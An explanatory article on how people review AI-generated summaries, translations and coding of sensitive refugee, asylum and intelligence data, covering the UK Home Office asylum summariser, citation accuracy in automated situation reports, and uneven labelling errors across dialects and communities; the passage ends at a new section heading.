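# Human review of AI summaries, translations and analyses of sensitive community and intelligence data

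## What does keeping a human in the loop mean in this work?

Keeping a human in the loop means that a person must examine an AI output, and can change or reject it, before anyone uses it. Aid agencies, asylum offices, health services and intelligence agencies use the phrase when describing how AI helps them summarise interviews, translate testimony, sort complaints and draft assessments. Britain's Home Office has piloted AI summaries of asylum interviews, and the CIA has produced an AI-generated intelligence report. The phrase covers practices as different as a caseworker comparing each summary with the recording and a manager skimming a finished report before signing it.

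### What a language model does with a text

Most of these tools run on a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to predict, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. Given an interview transcript and an instruction to summarise it, the model generates the words that its training makes likely in a summary. It translates the same way, by generating likely text in the other language. Coding means assigning passages to categories such as "fear of violence" so that staff can compare and count them, and the model does this by generating a likely label for each passage. This process doesn't require any check of the output against the transcript, though developers can add one.

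A language model's output usually reads well whether or not it is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical explanation for the false statements. They argue that producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling them from invalid ones, and show that a model's error rate after its first round of training is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to be wrong about at least a fifth of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers mostly grade models on tests that award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know",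 so guessing never lowers the score. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates.

When a model summarizes an interview, the facts are in the transcript, whereas a birthday quiz requires it to recall them. Models still make errors when the material is in front of them. The model given the birthday quiz was also asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, and it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The theory helps explain why a model fills a gap with something plausible, but it doesn't give an error rate for interview summaries, which someone has to measure.

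The two most important faults in such texts are fabrications, often called hallucinations, which are statements the source does not support, and missing content, which is something important in the source that the output leaves out. Neither is visible in the prose itself. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that models present invented content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, and that readers take polish for reliability. By contrast, a tired human note-taker leaves question marks and half-sentences, which at least show a reader where to look.

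### Community data and intelligence data

Community data is what people living through a crisis tell organisations in interviews, complaints and feedback, and also includes staff field notes. Intelligence data is the reports that agencies collect to inform a government's judgements about threats and about other states. It comes from human sources, technical sources such as intercepted messages and satellite images, and open sources such as news and social media.

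Sensitive community data and intelligence data can both get someone killed. Identifying people often doesn't require a name, because a village, an occupation and the number of children may be enough to pick out one family. In an intelligence report, a detail that only three people knew points to whoever passed it on. Much of the value of both kinds of data also comes from recording who saw the event, who only heard about it, and how sure they were.

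Community and intelligence data also overlap. A displaced person's account of who controls a road is feedback to an aid agency and intelligence to an army. Asylum offices rely on research about conditions in applicants' home countries. Students at the LSE (2026) considered using AI to summarise, tag and translate documents for ACCORD, an organisation that compiles such research, and judged the risk high because the material feeds into asylum decisions.

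### One statement on its way to a decision

The following statement is invented. A displaced woman is speaking to an aid worker, and her words appear here in English:

> We left after the men came the second time. They did not hit us, but they asked for my brother by name. My uncle says it was the land people. I think we could go back for the harvest, if someone goes with us. Please don't write the name of the village.

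The aid worker records her on a phone. The recording contains her voice, which could identify her. It does not show that her uncle is sitting beside her, though his presence may be why she quotes him.

If speech-to-text software misses a single "not" because of background noise, the transcript can report an assault that never happened. Even an accurate transcript will probably leave out the long pause before "I think".

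Translation requires choosing between possible meanings. Suppose that a speaker's language has a single word for brother and male cousin, and that "the land people" is a local nickname for a militia. Translating these as "brother" and "landowners" would read naturally in English, but both may be wrong. The risk of such errors is greater in a low-resource language, one with little digital text to train AI on, such as Rohingya or Pashto.

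The summary reads, "The family fled after threats from landowners and plans to return for the harvest." It cuts fifty-two words to fourteen and turns a conditional possibility into a plan. It leaves out the uncle, so hearsay now looks like fact. It also omits the man whom the visitors asked for by name, perhaps the most important detail for an asylum officer, since it suggests that somebody is looking for him in particular. The summary leaves out the village, as she requested, but it doesn't record her request, so the next person to open the file will not know that she made it.

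Coding reduces the summary to two labels, "land dispute" and "intends to return". Utkar (2026), a writer at the AI firm Omdena, reports in *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* that classifiers sort crisis messages less accurately when people use informal phrasing or mix languages.

At the end, a manager counts the families who intend to return and moves part of the food budget from the camp to the villages. Anyone who checks the table against the summary will find that they agree. Only someone who understands the language and goes back to the transcript or the recording will find what was lost. Human review here means checking an output against its source or against independent knowledge. Human interpreters and note-takers lose information at these steps too, but AI makes the chain much faster, so there are more statements that nobody has read in full.

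Some projects already combine several of these steps. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025) describes a local organisation in Afghanistan that uses software to pick out themes in voice recordings and handwritten notes from women's training sessions, and to predict who may drop out. Staff changed the timing of activities and added childcare and transport, and the organisation reports a 30% rise in completion rates. Childcare and transport might have produced much of that rise without AI, and the published account does not mention anyone checking the themes against the recordings.

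### Five places where a person can stand

*Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact* (Mandefro, 2026) reviews 11 projects for NetHope, which helps nonprofits adopt technology. All 11, by their own account, kept a human in the loop, but the humans did different jobs. At the Norwegian Refugee Council, experts verify a chatbot's answers against the organisation's policies. At the Pacific Disaster Center, analysts read AI risk assessments and make every final decision about alerts. There are five places for human judgement, from the choice of a tool to the finished product.

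Someone has to decide whether to use AI at all. An aid worker in Yemen told the Academy's interviewers about using AI to build a spreadsheet template that removes duplicate entries from a list of aid recipients, without uploading the list. Intervening later can't offer the same protection, because correcting a summary does not remove a village name from a company's server. This is also the time to reject a weak tool. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, advises in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) against putting a system into use while it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

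Setting the task means writing the instructions, choosing the categories and deciding what a summary must keep. If the coding form offers only "intends to return: yes or no", the woman's condition is lost whatever the model does, and even a reviewer with full authority to change the answer has nowhere to write "only with an escort".

Checking every output is the arrangement that fits the strict definition of a human in the loop. A reviewer compares each summary with its source before anyone relies on it. The reviewer has a duty to check and enough time to do it, not just the power to intervene. The EDPS checklist calls for a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during review. It also includes independent checks by more than one person for decisions with a high impact on someone's rights. These measures can use up a good part of the time the AI saved.

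Checking a sample takes less work than checking every output, but it only estimates how often the system goes wrong. The checklist gives 10% of decision records as an example and recommends that the sample include different types of outcome. Suppose that 10 summaries out of 500 contain a serious error and a reviewer draws 50 at random. On average the sample will include one of the 10, and about one time in three it will include none. A family whose summary falls outside the sample has had no human in the loop unless someone checks that summary elsewhere.

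Signing the final product makes a named person answerable for it, but that person may have read the sources carefully or only glanced at a document that somebody else, or other software, had already condensed twice. Mandefro found that the aid sector has no shared way to decide whether the developer, the organisation using the tool or the funder is accountable when an AI-informed decision causes harm.

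Reviewers need more than the ability to intervene for their oversight to be effective. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, enough information to judge the output, real freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish advisers formally had a means of intervening, but little of the information or freedom they needed. Wagner (2025) also considers how much time reviewers get and what liability attaches to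 their decisions.

European regulators make a similar distinction. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". If staff routinely apply a system's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as fully automated.

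### Overreliance and the two reviewer errors

Overreliance means using an AI output beyond what its reliability warrants. Ibrahim and colleagues treat it as a behaviour and distinguish it from trust, which is a state of mind. In an overstretched office, a caseworker may have little trust in a summary but paste it into the file anyway because forty more are waiting. Training that makes staff more sceptical will not help that caseworker much. People may also make the opposite mistake and reject a system's sound advice because they have seen it go wrong before.

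Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over other information, including contrary evidence. It leads to two kinds of mistake, which the psychologist Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments with simulated flight tasks and written scenarios. In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong output without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system failed to flag it.

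A reviewer could make either error with the invented statement. One who sees "if someone goes with us" in the transcript and still approves "plans to return" commits an error of commission. If a tool that highlights passages suggesting danger to a particular person fails to highlight the line about the brother, a reviewer who reads only the highlights will miss him, which is an error of omission. Checking the tool's output, however carefully, does little to prevent this second error, because the evidence is in a passage the tool did not highlight.

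### How far aid workers already use AI

The best figures come from two surveys by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, which trains aid workers, and Data Friendly Space, a nonprofit that owns an AI platform for the aid sector. The 2025 survey had respondents from 144 countries and territories. The Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports on the follow-up.

| | May–June 2025 | January 2026 |
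|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,539 | 1,729 |
| Have used AI for work | 93% | 95.3% |
| Use it daily or weekly | 70% | 75.0% |
| Believe it has improved decisions | 38% | 54.0% |
| Say their organisation has a formal AI policy | 22% | 23.3% |
| Say AI is widely integrated in their organisation | 8% | 9.0% |

Confidence in AI results grew far faster than the rules for using AI. In January 2026, 45% of respondents said their organisation had no AI policy, and another 16% said one was in preparation. Daily use was highest in local organisations, but only 13% of their staff reported a policy, compared with 31% in international charities and 39% in UN agencies. About two-thirds of respondents used commercial tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and the most common uses included synthesising information and translating.

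These percentages probably overstate use across the sector. Respondents chose to take part, and the 2025 survey reached them largely through the two organisations' own online networks, whose members are probably comfortable with technology. The figures also count people, not organisations, so several colleagues may be describing the same missing policy. In *84% of charities use AI but only 23% use it strategically*, Lake (2026) reports on a smaller, more recent survey of British charities, with 118 respondents, and notes that policies lag behind use there too.

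The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* attributes the spread of AI to rising needs, shrinking funds and exhausted teams. Careful review is also hardest under these conditions. Where no policy exists, a single worker may decide whether to put an interview into a commercial chatbot, write the prompt and judge the answer, all without involving a colleague. By January 2026, 29.8% of respondents were also using AI agents, software that takes actions on a user's behalf. Reviewing an agent's work before use means stopping the agent before it sends a message or changes a record.

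## What goes wrong when AI summarises interviews and field notes?

All summaries leave things out, and a good one leaves out what its reader can do without. The errors that matter change what the person said or drop something the decision depends on. An invented answer from an Iranian applicant's asylum interview, about a visit from the police, is enough to show the main kinds:

> They came to the shop in March, I think, or just after the new year. They kept me for two nights. My cousin says they broke his hand, but I was not there. One officer told me not to pray at that house again.

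| Kind of error | Faulty summary | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | "Police beat the applicant in custody." | Two nights in custody, no mention of a beating |
| Missing content | No mention of the prayer house | An officer's warning not to pray there again |
| Lost hedge | "Police came in March." | "In March, I think, or just after the new year" |
| Claim moved to the wrong speaker or date | "The applicant saw police break a cousin's hand." | The cousin's account; the applicant was not there |
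| Particular case turned into a general one | "Police stop people from praying in private homes." | One officer, one house |

AI summaries can get dates wrong as easily as they get speakers wrong. If an interviewee says an arrest happened at "the new year" and means the Iranian new year, in late March, a model that assumes 1 January will date the arrest nearly three months too early. Field notes are prone to the same errors because people write them in shorthand for themselves. A model can turn an aid worker's question, "well dry? ask M.", into the statement "The well is dry."

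Small changes of wording like these can lead to an asylum claim being refused. Asylum officers judge an account's credibility partly by whether it stays the same each time the applicant tells it. If the summary has "March" and the applicant later says "early April", the asylum officer sees a contradiction that the applicant never made. A generalised statement can do similar damage if research on the country doesn't support it. Leaving out the officer's warning removes the only sign that the case is about religion, which is one of the grounds for refugee status.

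*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Peters and Chin-Yee that compared models' summaries of research articles with the originals and with experts' digests. The models tended to exaggerate claims and overgeneralise. Interviews may well contain even fewer cues to prevent this, because a research article usually states whom it studied, whereas few interviewees add that what they are saying applies only to their own village.

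Akpinar and colleagues also tested whether readers can recognise a model's writing, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model even by 2024 standards. They showed 69 people with a background in machine learning or computing three versions of research abstracts: one by the original authors, one written by the model and one edited by it. Participants couldn't reliably tell which was which, though they were confident they could.

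### Why missing content is the hardest to see

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than fabrications. If a summary falsely says that the police beat an applicant, a reviewer who doubts it can search the transcript and find no mention of a beating. But if the summary leaves out an officer's warning, nothing in the text prompts the reviewer to check, and the summary reads like a complete account of an unexplained arrest.

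Finding what a summary leaves out takes much more work than checking the statements in it. Interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). A reviewer can check twenty statements by finding the relevant passage for each, but has to read the whole transcript to find omissions, which is the work the summary was meant to reduce. Links from each statement to its source make the statements faster to check but do little to help reviewers find what is missing.

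Content missing from a summary can even become evidence against the applicant. A caseworker who has read only the summary may believe that the applicant never raised religion and treat a later mention of it as an invention. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the applicant, the person who knows what the summary should contain, never sees it.

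### The Home Office pilot

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides asylum claims. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to turn an interview transcript into a short document that reminds the caseworker what the claim is about. In 2024 the ministry tried the tool in two eight-week phases at two offices, chosen because they were available. In May and June, 60 caseworkers used the tool and a comparison group of 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 worked without it. Over both phases, the caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

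Technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before any caseworker saw it. They removed 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The Home Office found that caseworkers using the remaining summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than the comparison group, a 32% reduction. That implies about 72 minutes per transcript without the tool and 49 with it.

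Users liked the tool, with reservations. Of the 26 who answered a survey after the first phase, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using it, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six of the 26. The summaries did not include references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said they saved hardly any time because the references were missing.

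The Home Office also scored a sample of decisions from both groups with its standard quality-assurance system. A similar share passed in each group, and the reviewers linked none of the failures to the tool. The evaluation doesn't give the sample size, so it's hard to know how large a difference the check could have detected. For the most common nationality, claim outcomes did not differ significantly between the two groups. There were too few claims to test this for every group of applicants.

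### What the pilot could not show

The specialists were right to screen the summaries to protect the applicants in the pilot, but the screening also removed the errors that caseworkers would otherwise have had to catch. The pilot therefore tested how people work with summaries that an expert has already approved, and its finding on decision quality applies only to such summaries. A pilot of human review would leave some known errors in the summaries, with safeguards for the applicants, and count how many the caseworkers found.

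The evaluators interviewed 11 caseworkers to look for overreliance. None felt that a summary had influenced their decisions, or that it could, since the tool doesn't replace any stage of the process. But people may not notice their own overreliance. For example, a caseworker who skims a page because the summary mentioned nothing of interest there has no reason to remember that page.

The survey evidence is thin as well. Only 43% of the first test group replied. In the second phase, six people replied (13% of the group), and the Home Office left their answers out. The case logs were self-reported, and the Home Office warns of recall errors and of bias in who chose to respond. It doesn't describe assigning people to groups at random, so the caseworkers with the tool may already have been quicker readers. The 23 minutes also covers only the caseworkers' time, not the hours specialists spent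 checking every summary.

Nobody measured how often caseworkers who read 50 pages unaided miss or misremember something important, which may have made the tool look worse than it is. If caseworkers make such mistakes in more than 9% of cases, a summary with a 9% error rate could still help them, provided they also read the transcript.

### From pilot to daily use

The pilot's figures were still the government's evidence when the tool went live. Asked about error rates, Norris (2026) repeated the 9% and the 23% in *Asylum*, a ministerial answer to Parliament dated 20 April. Eight days later, in a second answer under the same heading, Norris said the tool had become operational as of 27 April.

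*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports that all asylum caseworkers now have the tool. The group identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. It pieced together most of what the public knows about the live tool from parliamentary questions, ministers' letters and freedom of information requests.

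Specialists now check only a sample. Between April and July 2026 they checked 203 summaries, and 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. If they drew the sample at random, the failure rate across all summaries was probably between 17% and 28%. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 of them (15% of the original 203) failed again, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

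These rates and the pilot's 9% come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't support Open Rights Group's conclusion that errors have become more common. In the pilot, a summary failed if it was inaccurate or had missing information. A live summary fails if specialists find it of no use for getting oriented in the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency, according to a Home Office reply that Illingworth quotes. One of the marking form's five criteria, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score can't fail a summary. A specialist might still reject such a summary as useless, but the rule doesn't require it. The live check is therefore weakest at catching omissions, which are the errors caseworkers are least able to see.

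The group's claim that specialists checked just 0.3% of summaries is also less certain than it looks. The figure comes from dividing 203 checked summaries by an estimated 70,000 cases handled over the four months, and the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many of those cases had a summary. But even if only one in ten did, about 97% of summaries went out with no specialist check. In the pilot, an expert checked every summary before it reached the caseworker, whereas for most applicants today the caseworker is the only person who can stop a bad one.

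### Does the caseworker read the transcript?

The government argues that a faulty summary can do little harm because caseworkers don't rely on it. Norris told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks assess whether they have considered every document. In October 2026 a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that the tools only help staff navigate interview records and policy information, and "cannot be used in isolation". The spokesperson also said that the department monitors the tools' performance and will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

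This is a good defence if caseworkers do read every page, because they will come across the officer's warning about the prayer house whether or not the summary mentions it. The critics reply that caseworkers do not have to verify the AI's output against the original material, so the quality of oversight depends on each individual (Alsherif and Deen, 2026, *AI in Asylum Decisions*). Both sides can be right, since caseworkers can be required to read the transcript without being required to check the summary against it.

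The time saving makes the government's position harder to defend. The 23 minutes came out of the time spent reviewing transcripts, and Illingworth argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. This slightly overstates the problem, since people read faster when they already know the outline of a story, and pilot users described the summary as a refresher. But users who spent a third less time on a long transcript could easily have skimmed parts of it, and the pilot didn't record which pages they read.

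Caseworkers' working conditions give them good reasons to skim. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) describes the system in the second half of 2025, before the summariser went live. Of the 252 decision-makers who answered the survey question, 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output and 2% said quality. The official borders inspector also found that routine quality checks aimed to cover only 2% of decisions. In the year to October 2025, 54% of the decisions checked were satisfactory, against a target of 75%. These are mostly failings of people working without a summariser, so they don't count against the tool, but they weaken the argument that existing checks will catch its mistakes. Illingworth notes that the monthly quality check doesn't cover the summaries, and the inbox where caseworkers can report a bad one received seven reports in four months.

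Tuckett found cases in which interviewers asked applicants to keep their answers short or failed to explore important facts. Even an accurate summary of the transcript from such an interview can leave out the most important part of the applicant's claim.

Critics also object to the Home Office calling the pilot's 9% a "small proportion". Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025), written for the campaign group Foxglove, questions whether errors in nearly one case in ten can count as small when lives may depend on the outcome. At the end of 2024, 90,686 asylum cases were waiting for a first decision. If each had one summary, 9% would be about 8,200 faulty summaries. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that nobody outside the Home Office knows how the errors divide by nationality, language or case complexity. An average of 9% could hide a much higher rate among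 applicants from one country.

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend the tools and commission an independent audit, and a legal opinion that the group paid for concludes that their use is probably unlawful. The group also questions whether the tools have made the system any faster. According to EIN, it calculates that the Home Office has made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month on average since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%. This doesn't show that the summariser slowed anyone down, because decision-makers were already leaving at a rate of 42% a year before it was introduced, which could reduce output by itself. But there is no sign in the figures of the time saving expected from the pilot.

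Outside scrutiny has been limited. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on freedom of information disputes, allowed the Home Office to withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The borders inspector is considering whether to examine the tools next year, according to the WIRED story that Bot Mutiny summarises. The inspector's remark, quoted in press coverage, that a tool's effectiveness and reliability were "varied" is about a different tool, Asylum Policy Search, which answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in applicants' home countries.

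Tuckett found evidence that caseworkers had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, and 38 of the 252 surveyed said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones. Any checks the Home Office builds around its own summariser won't cover summaries that caseworkers make with other tools.

### Situation reports with citations

The pilot's users complained that they couldn't trace a statement back to the transcript. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) describes a research system that gives a reference for every statement. The system writes situation reports, the briefings that aid agencies use to keep track of a crisis. It turns source documents into a finished report without human involvement, for less than $2 per report.

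The software splits the documents into four-sentence passages and groups them by topic. GPT-4o then writes questions about each group, such as what warnings the authorities have issued about a volcano. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, throws out questions that are vague, political or about the wrong country. It answers the rest from passages that a search tool retrieves, citing a source for each part of the answer. Finally, GPT-4o condenses the answers into summaries and keeps the citations.

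The team tried this on 13 events, including floods in Nigeria, gang violence in Haiti and the war in Sudan, with 1,117 documents in all. Annotators took ten answers from each event and compared 983 claims and 1,146 citations with the cited passages. Two measures came out of this:

- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. The result was 76.3%, with another 5.9% giving partial support.
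- **Citation recall** is the share of statements that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. The result was 76.4%, with another 5.9% partly supported.

Almost one claim in four therefore goes beyond what its citations show. The answers contained seven or eight claims on average, so a typical answer had nearly two that its sources did not fully support. Decostanzi and colleagues write in their text that 13.4% of claims had no support at all, but the percentages in their results table leave 17.7%.

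Not all of these statements were false. Some combined several passages to reach a conclusion that none of them stated, and others may have been true but cited the wrong document. In the team's manual analysis, 3.0% of citations were attached to fabricated content. The model's output also tended to include speculation after a statement that the sources gave no clear answer. The superscript citation looks the same in all these cases, so readers can tell them apart only by opening the source.

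Citation recall starts from the statements in the report and works back to the documents, so despite its name it does not measure missing content. If the documents described a cholera outbreak and the report never mentioned it, both scores could be perfect. Five humanitarian experts also judged the reports as a whole, and three of the four who ranked the systems preferred this one to two alternatives. They liked its depth and the ability to trace claims, but none of the three systems did particularly well on reliability.

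Decostanzi and colleagues conclude that language models can produce accurate and verifiable situation reports on their own. Their figures are better evidence that the reports are verifiable than that they are accurate. The system produces a cheap draft that someone can check, but a quarter of its statements need more than a quick check. The task was also easier than summarising interviews, because the sources were published reports and news articles, in which a writer had usually already sorted out who said what and when.

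The models in these tests are now well behind the best available. Newer ones may well make fewer errors, but the error rate depends on the instructions and the kind of document as well as the model. The rate can also change without any decision by the office. Open Rights Group warns that Microsoft, whose cloud service hosts the Home Office's model, regularly updates and replaces model versions. An office that switches to a better model, or whose supplier does, needs to measure the errors again on its own interviews.

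## Can AI code and count what people say without distorting it?

Agencies code responses so that they can count them, for instance to learn which of two camps is more afraid of violence. A wrong summary harms the person it describes, while coding errors can distort the count. These errors may cancel out, or they may make the camps appear to differ when they don't. Even a model that labels most answers correctly can produce a false comparison if it makes mistakes more often on one group's answers.

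### How people code

Researchers usually start coding by reading a subset of the responses, noting what people talk about and grouping these notes into draft categories. They write a codebook, which defines each category and gives examples of what belongs in it. Two of them then apply it separately to the same responses and rewrite the definitions where they disagreed. Once the categories stop changing, somebody codes the rest.

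Hudde and Taflinger (2026), in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, worked this way with 1,419 young Americans' answers to a question about dating a supporter of the other party. They developed 15 codes in four groups: unwilling, willing, "it depends" and a residual group. They put a respondent who would date a Republican "as long as they have common sense" under "it depends" because the answer included a condition. The instructions for coders were about two pages long.

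Much of the judgement goes into choosing the categories. Dunivin (2025), in *Scaling hermeneutics*, describes coding as an interpretive practice that shapes the research questions themselves. Gao, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency with Rigor!*, built a tool on a similar view. The software groups similar passages and checks the groups against the data, and the analyst interprets them. The grouping also needs to be checked. When Isaacs (2025) gave models hundreds of passages from humanitarian texts to sort into categories, the models consistently left some out, despite instructions not to. A need that is left out at this stage gets no category and is not counted later.

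### Measuring agreement

Two coders who agree on most answers may be agreeing largely by chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders label 100 answers and each applies "safety concern" to 30 of them. If they assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on about 58 answers. If they actually agree on 86, kappa is (0.86 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

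Percent agreement can look excellent when a category is rare, even if coders seldom apply it to the same answers. Suppose two coders each apply "trafficking" to five of 100 answers, and only one answer gets the label from both. They agree on 92 of the 100 answers, but kappa is just 0.16.

Researchers comparing a model with human codes often use the F1 score instead. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it finds:

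F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. A model that never applies the "trafficking" label would match either coder on 95 of 100 answers but have an F1 score of 0. Both measures show how closely the model's codes match those of particular people, but they don't establish what the speaker meant.

### Errors that create a gap

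In this invented example, an agency collects 1,000 responses from each of two communities, and 30% of people in each have a safety concern. People in one community tend to speak directly ("we are afraid of the men at the checkpoint"), and people in the other indirectly ("we don't fetch water after four now"). The model's recall is 90% for the direct speakers and 50% for the indirect speakers, and its false positive rate is 5% for both.

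| | Direct speakers | Indirect speakers |
|---|---|---|
| People with a safety concern | 300 | 300 |
| Concerns the model finds | 270 | 150 |
| People it flags wrongly | 35 | 35 |
| Reported rate | 30.5% | 18.5% |

The agency sees a gap of 12 points and sends its protection staff to the direct speakers. Collecting 100,000 responses from each community would leave the gap at 12 points and make it look more certain.

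Errors that fall equally on both communities do less harm. If recall were 70% for both, the model would report 24.5% for each, which is too low but shows no gap. Equal errors also shrink real differences, multiplying them by recall minus the false positive rate. With a 5% false positive rate, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6.5. Equal errors could therefore lead an agency to overlook a real difference, but not to report one that doesn't exist.

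An overall accuracy score can hide the problem. The model in the example labels 87.5% of all responses correctly and has an F1 of 0.77. The gap appears only when the two groups are scored separately, with 0.89 for direct speakers and 0.62 for indirect speakers. Soria, in *High Agreement, Different Stories*, reports a similar problem in real data. Eight models coded 3,200 survey responses and agreed with a human consensus on 82–97% of decisions in each category, yet their codes changed the demographic patterns in the results.

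### Rohingya refugees and their neighbours

The best-known evidence of uneven errors in crisis data comes from Cox's Bazar, the Bangladeshi district with the main Rohingya refugee camps. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) draws on 2,407 transcripts of interviews in which refugees and Bangladeshi residents talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists coded 789 of these by hand, and the paper tests language models on 19 of their categories, such as religious aspirations and low ambition for the child's education.

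Ashwin and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. For each category, they gave the model a definition and four worked examples, and told it to explain its reasoning before choosing a label. They also trained a small classifier for each category on the sociologists' codes, a method they call iQual, and kept back 200 interviews for testing.

The trained classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and less than 0.30 for either version of Llama 2. GPT-3.5 still labelled 91% of cases correctly, because most categories are absent from most answers. Its main fault was applying categories too often, and it overused some far more than others. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' codes, but about three times as common in GPT-3.5's.

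Ashwin and colleagues tested whether the errors were random by trying to predict them from facts about the interviewee, including refugee status, education and sex. These facts predicted the language models' errors in many categories, but predicted the trained classifiers' errors in only one of 19, which is what chance alone would produce. The sociologists' codes showed refugees expressing low educational ambitions significantly more often than their neighbours, whereas GPT-3.5's codes showed a weak difference in the opposite direction. GPT-3.5's codes also suggested that parents had low ambitions more often when the eldest child was a boy, but the sociologists' codes gave no evidence of this.

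Ashwin and colleagues recommend training small classifiers on expert codes. They argue that a team needs some expert codes anyway to find out whether a language model is biased, so it may as well use them for training too. In their data, the classifiers gave the same estimates as the sociologists' codes, with narrower margins of error.

The comparison somewhat favoured the classifiers, which could learn from hundreds of interviews coded by the same sociologists whose judgement was the standard for accuracy, while the language models got only four examples per category. The team also worked with machine translations into English, so some apparent coding errors may be translation errors. These limitations affect the comparison between methods more than the finding that the language models' errors varied with refugee status and other traits.

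The models are also old. The journal version (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2025), published online in May 2025, lists ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 (released in July 2023) and Llama 3 (April 2024) among its keywords. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about the models an agency would use today. The journal version also recommends trained classifiers a little more cautiously, as something that "may be preferable".

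### Do newer models still make uneven errors?

In early 2026, AI models' labels depended on dialect as well as content, at least for American English. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 35 pairs of short texts. Each pair expressed the same content in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. On average, models labelled the vernacular version angry 15 percentage points more often and toxic 9 points more often. All 19 models labelled the vernacular version angry more often, but the difference was statistically significant for only nine.

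The largest gap, 77 points, was for professional tone. This gap is harder to interpret, because human coders may also take dialect into account when judging professional tone, and the experiment had none for comparison. The anger result is more worrying for anyone sorting complaints, since the two versions make the same complaint.

Törnberg also put different names into otherwise identical biographical sketches. Most of the resulting shifts were under five points, and all 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, the reverse of the usual prejudice. But the same models rated writers of the vernacular texts as less hireable. An agency that tests for bias by swapping names could therefore approve a model that still rates people lower for how they talk. The cues were all American, so we can't infer from them how large the effect would be for,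 say, two dialects of Pashto.

Törnberg warns that comparing the model with a small human-coded sample is unlikely to expose such effects. In the invented example, a random check of 50 responses would include about 25 from the indirect speakers, and seven or eight of those would contain a safety concern. The model would miss about four of these concerns, compared with one or none among the direct speakers. A manager could easily attribute that difference to chance.

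### Needs people state and needs they imply

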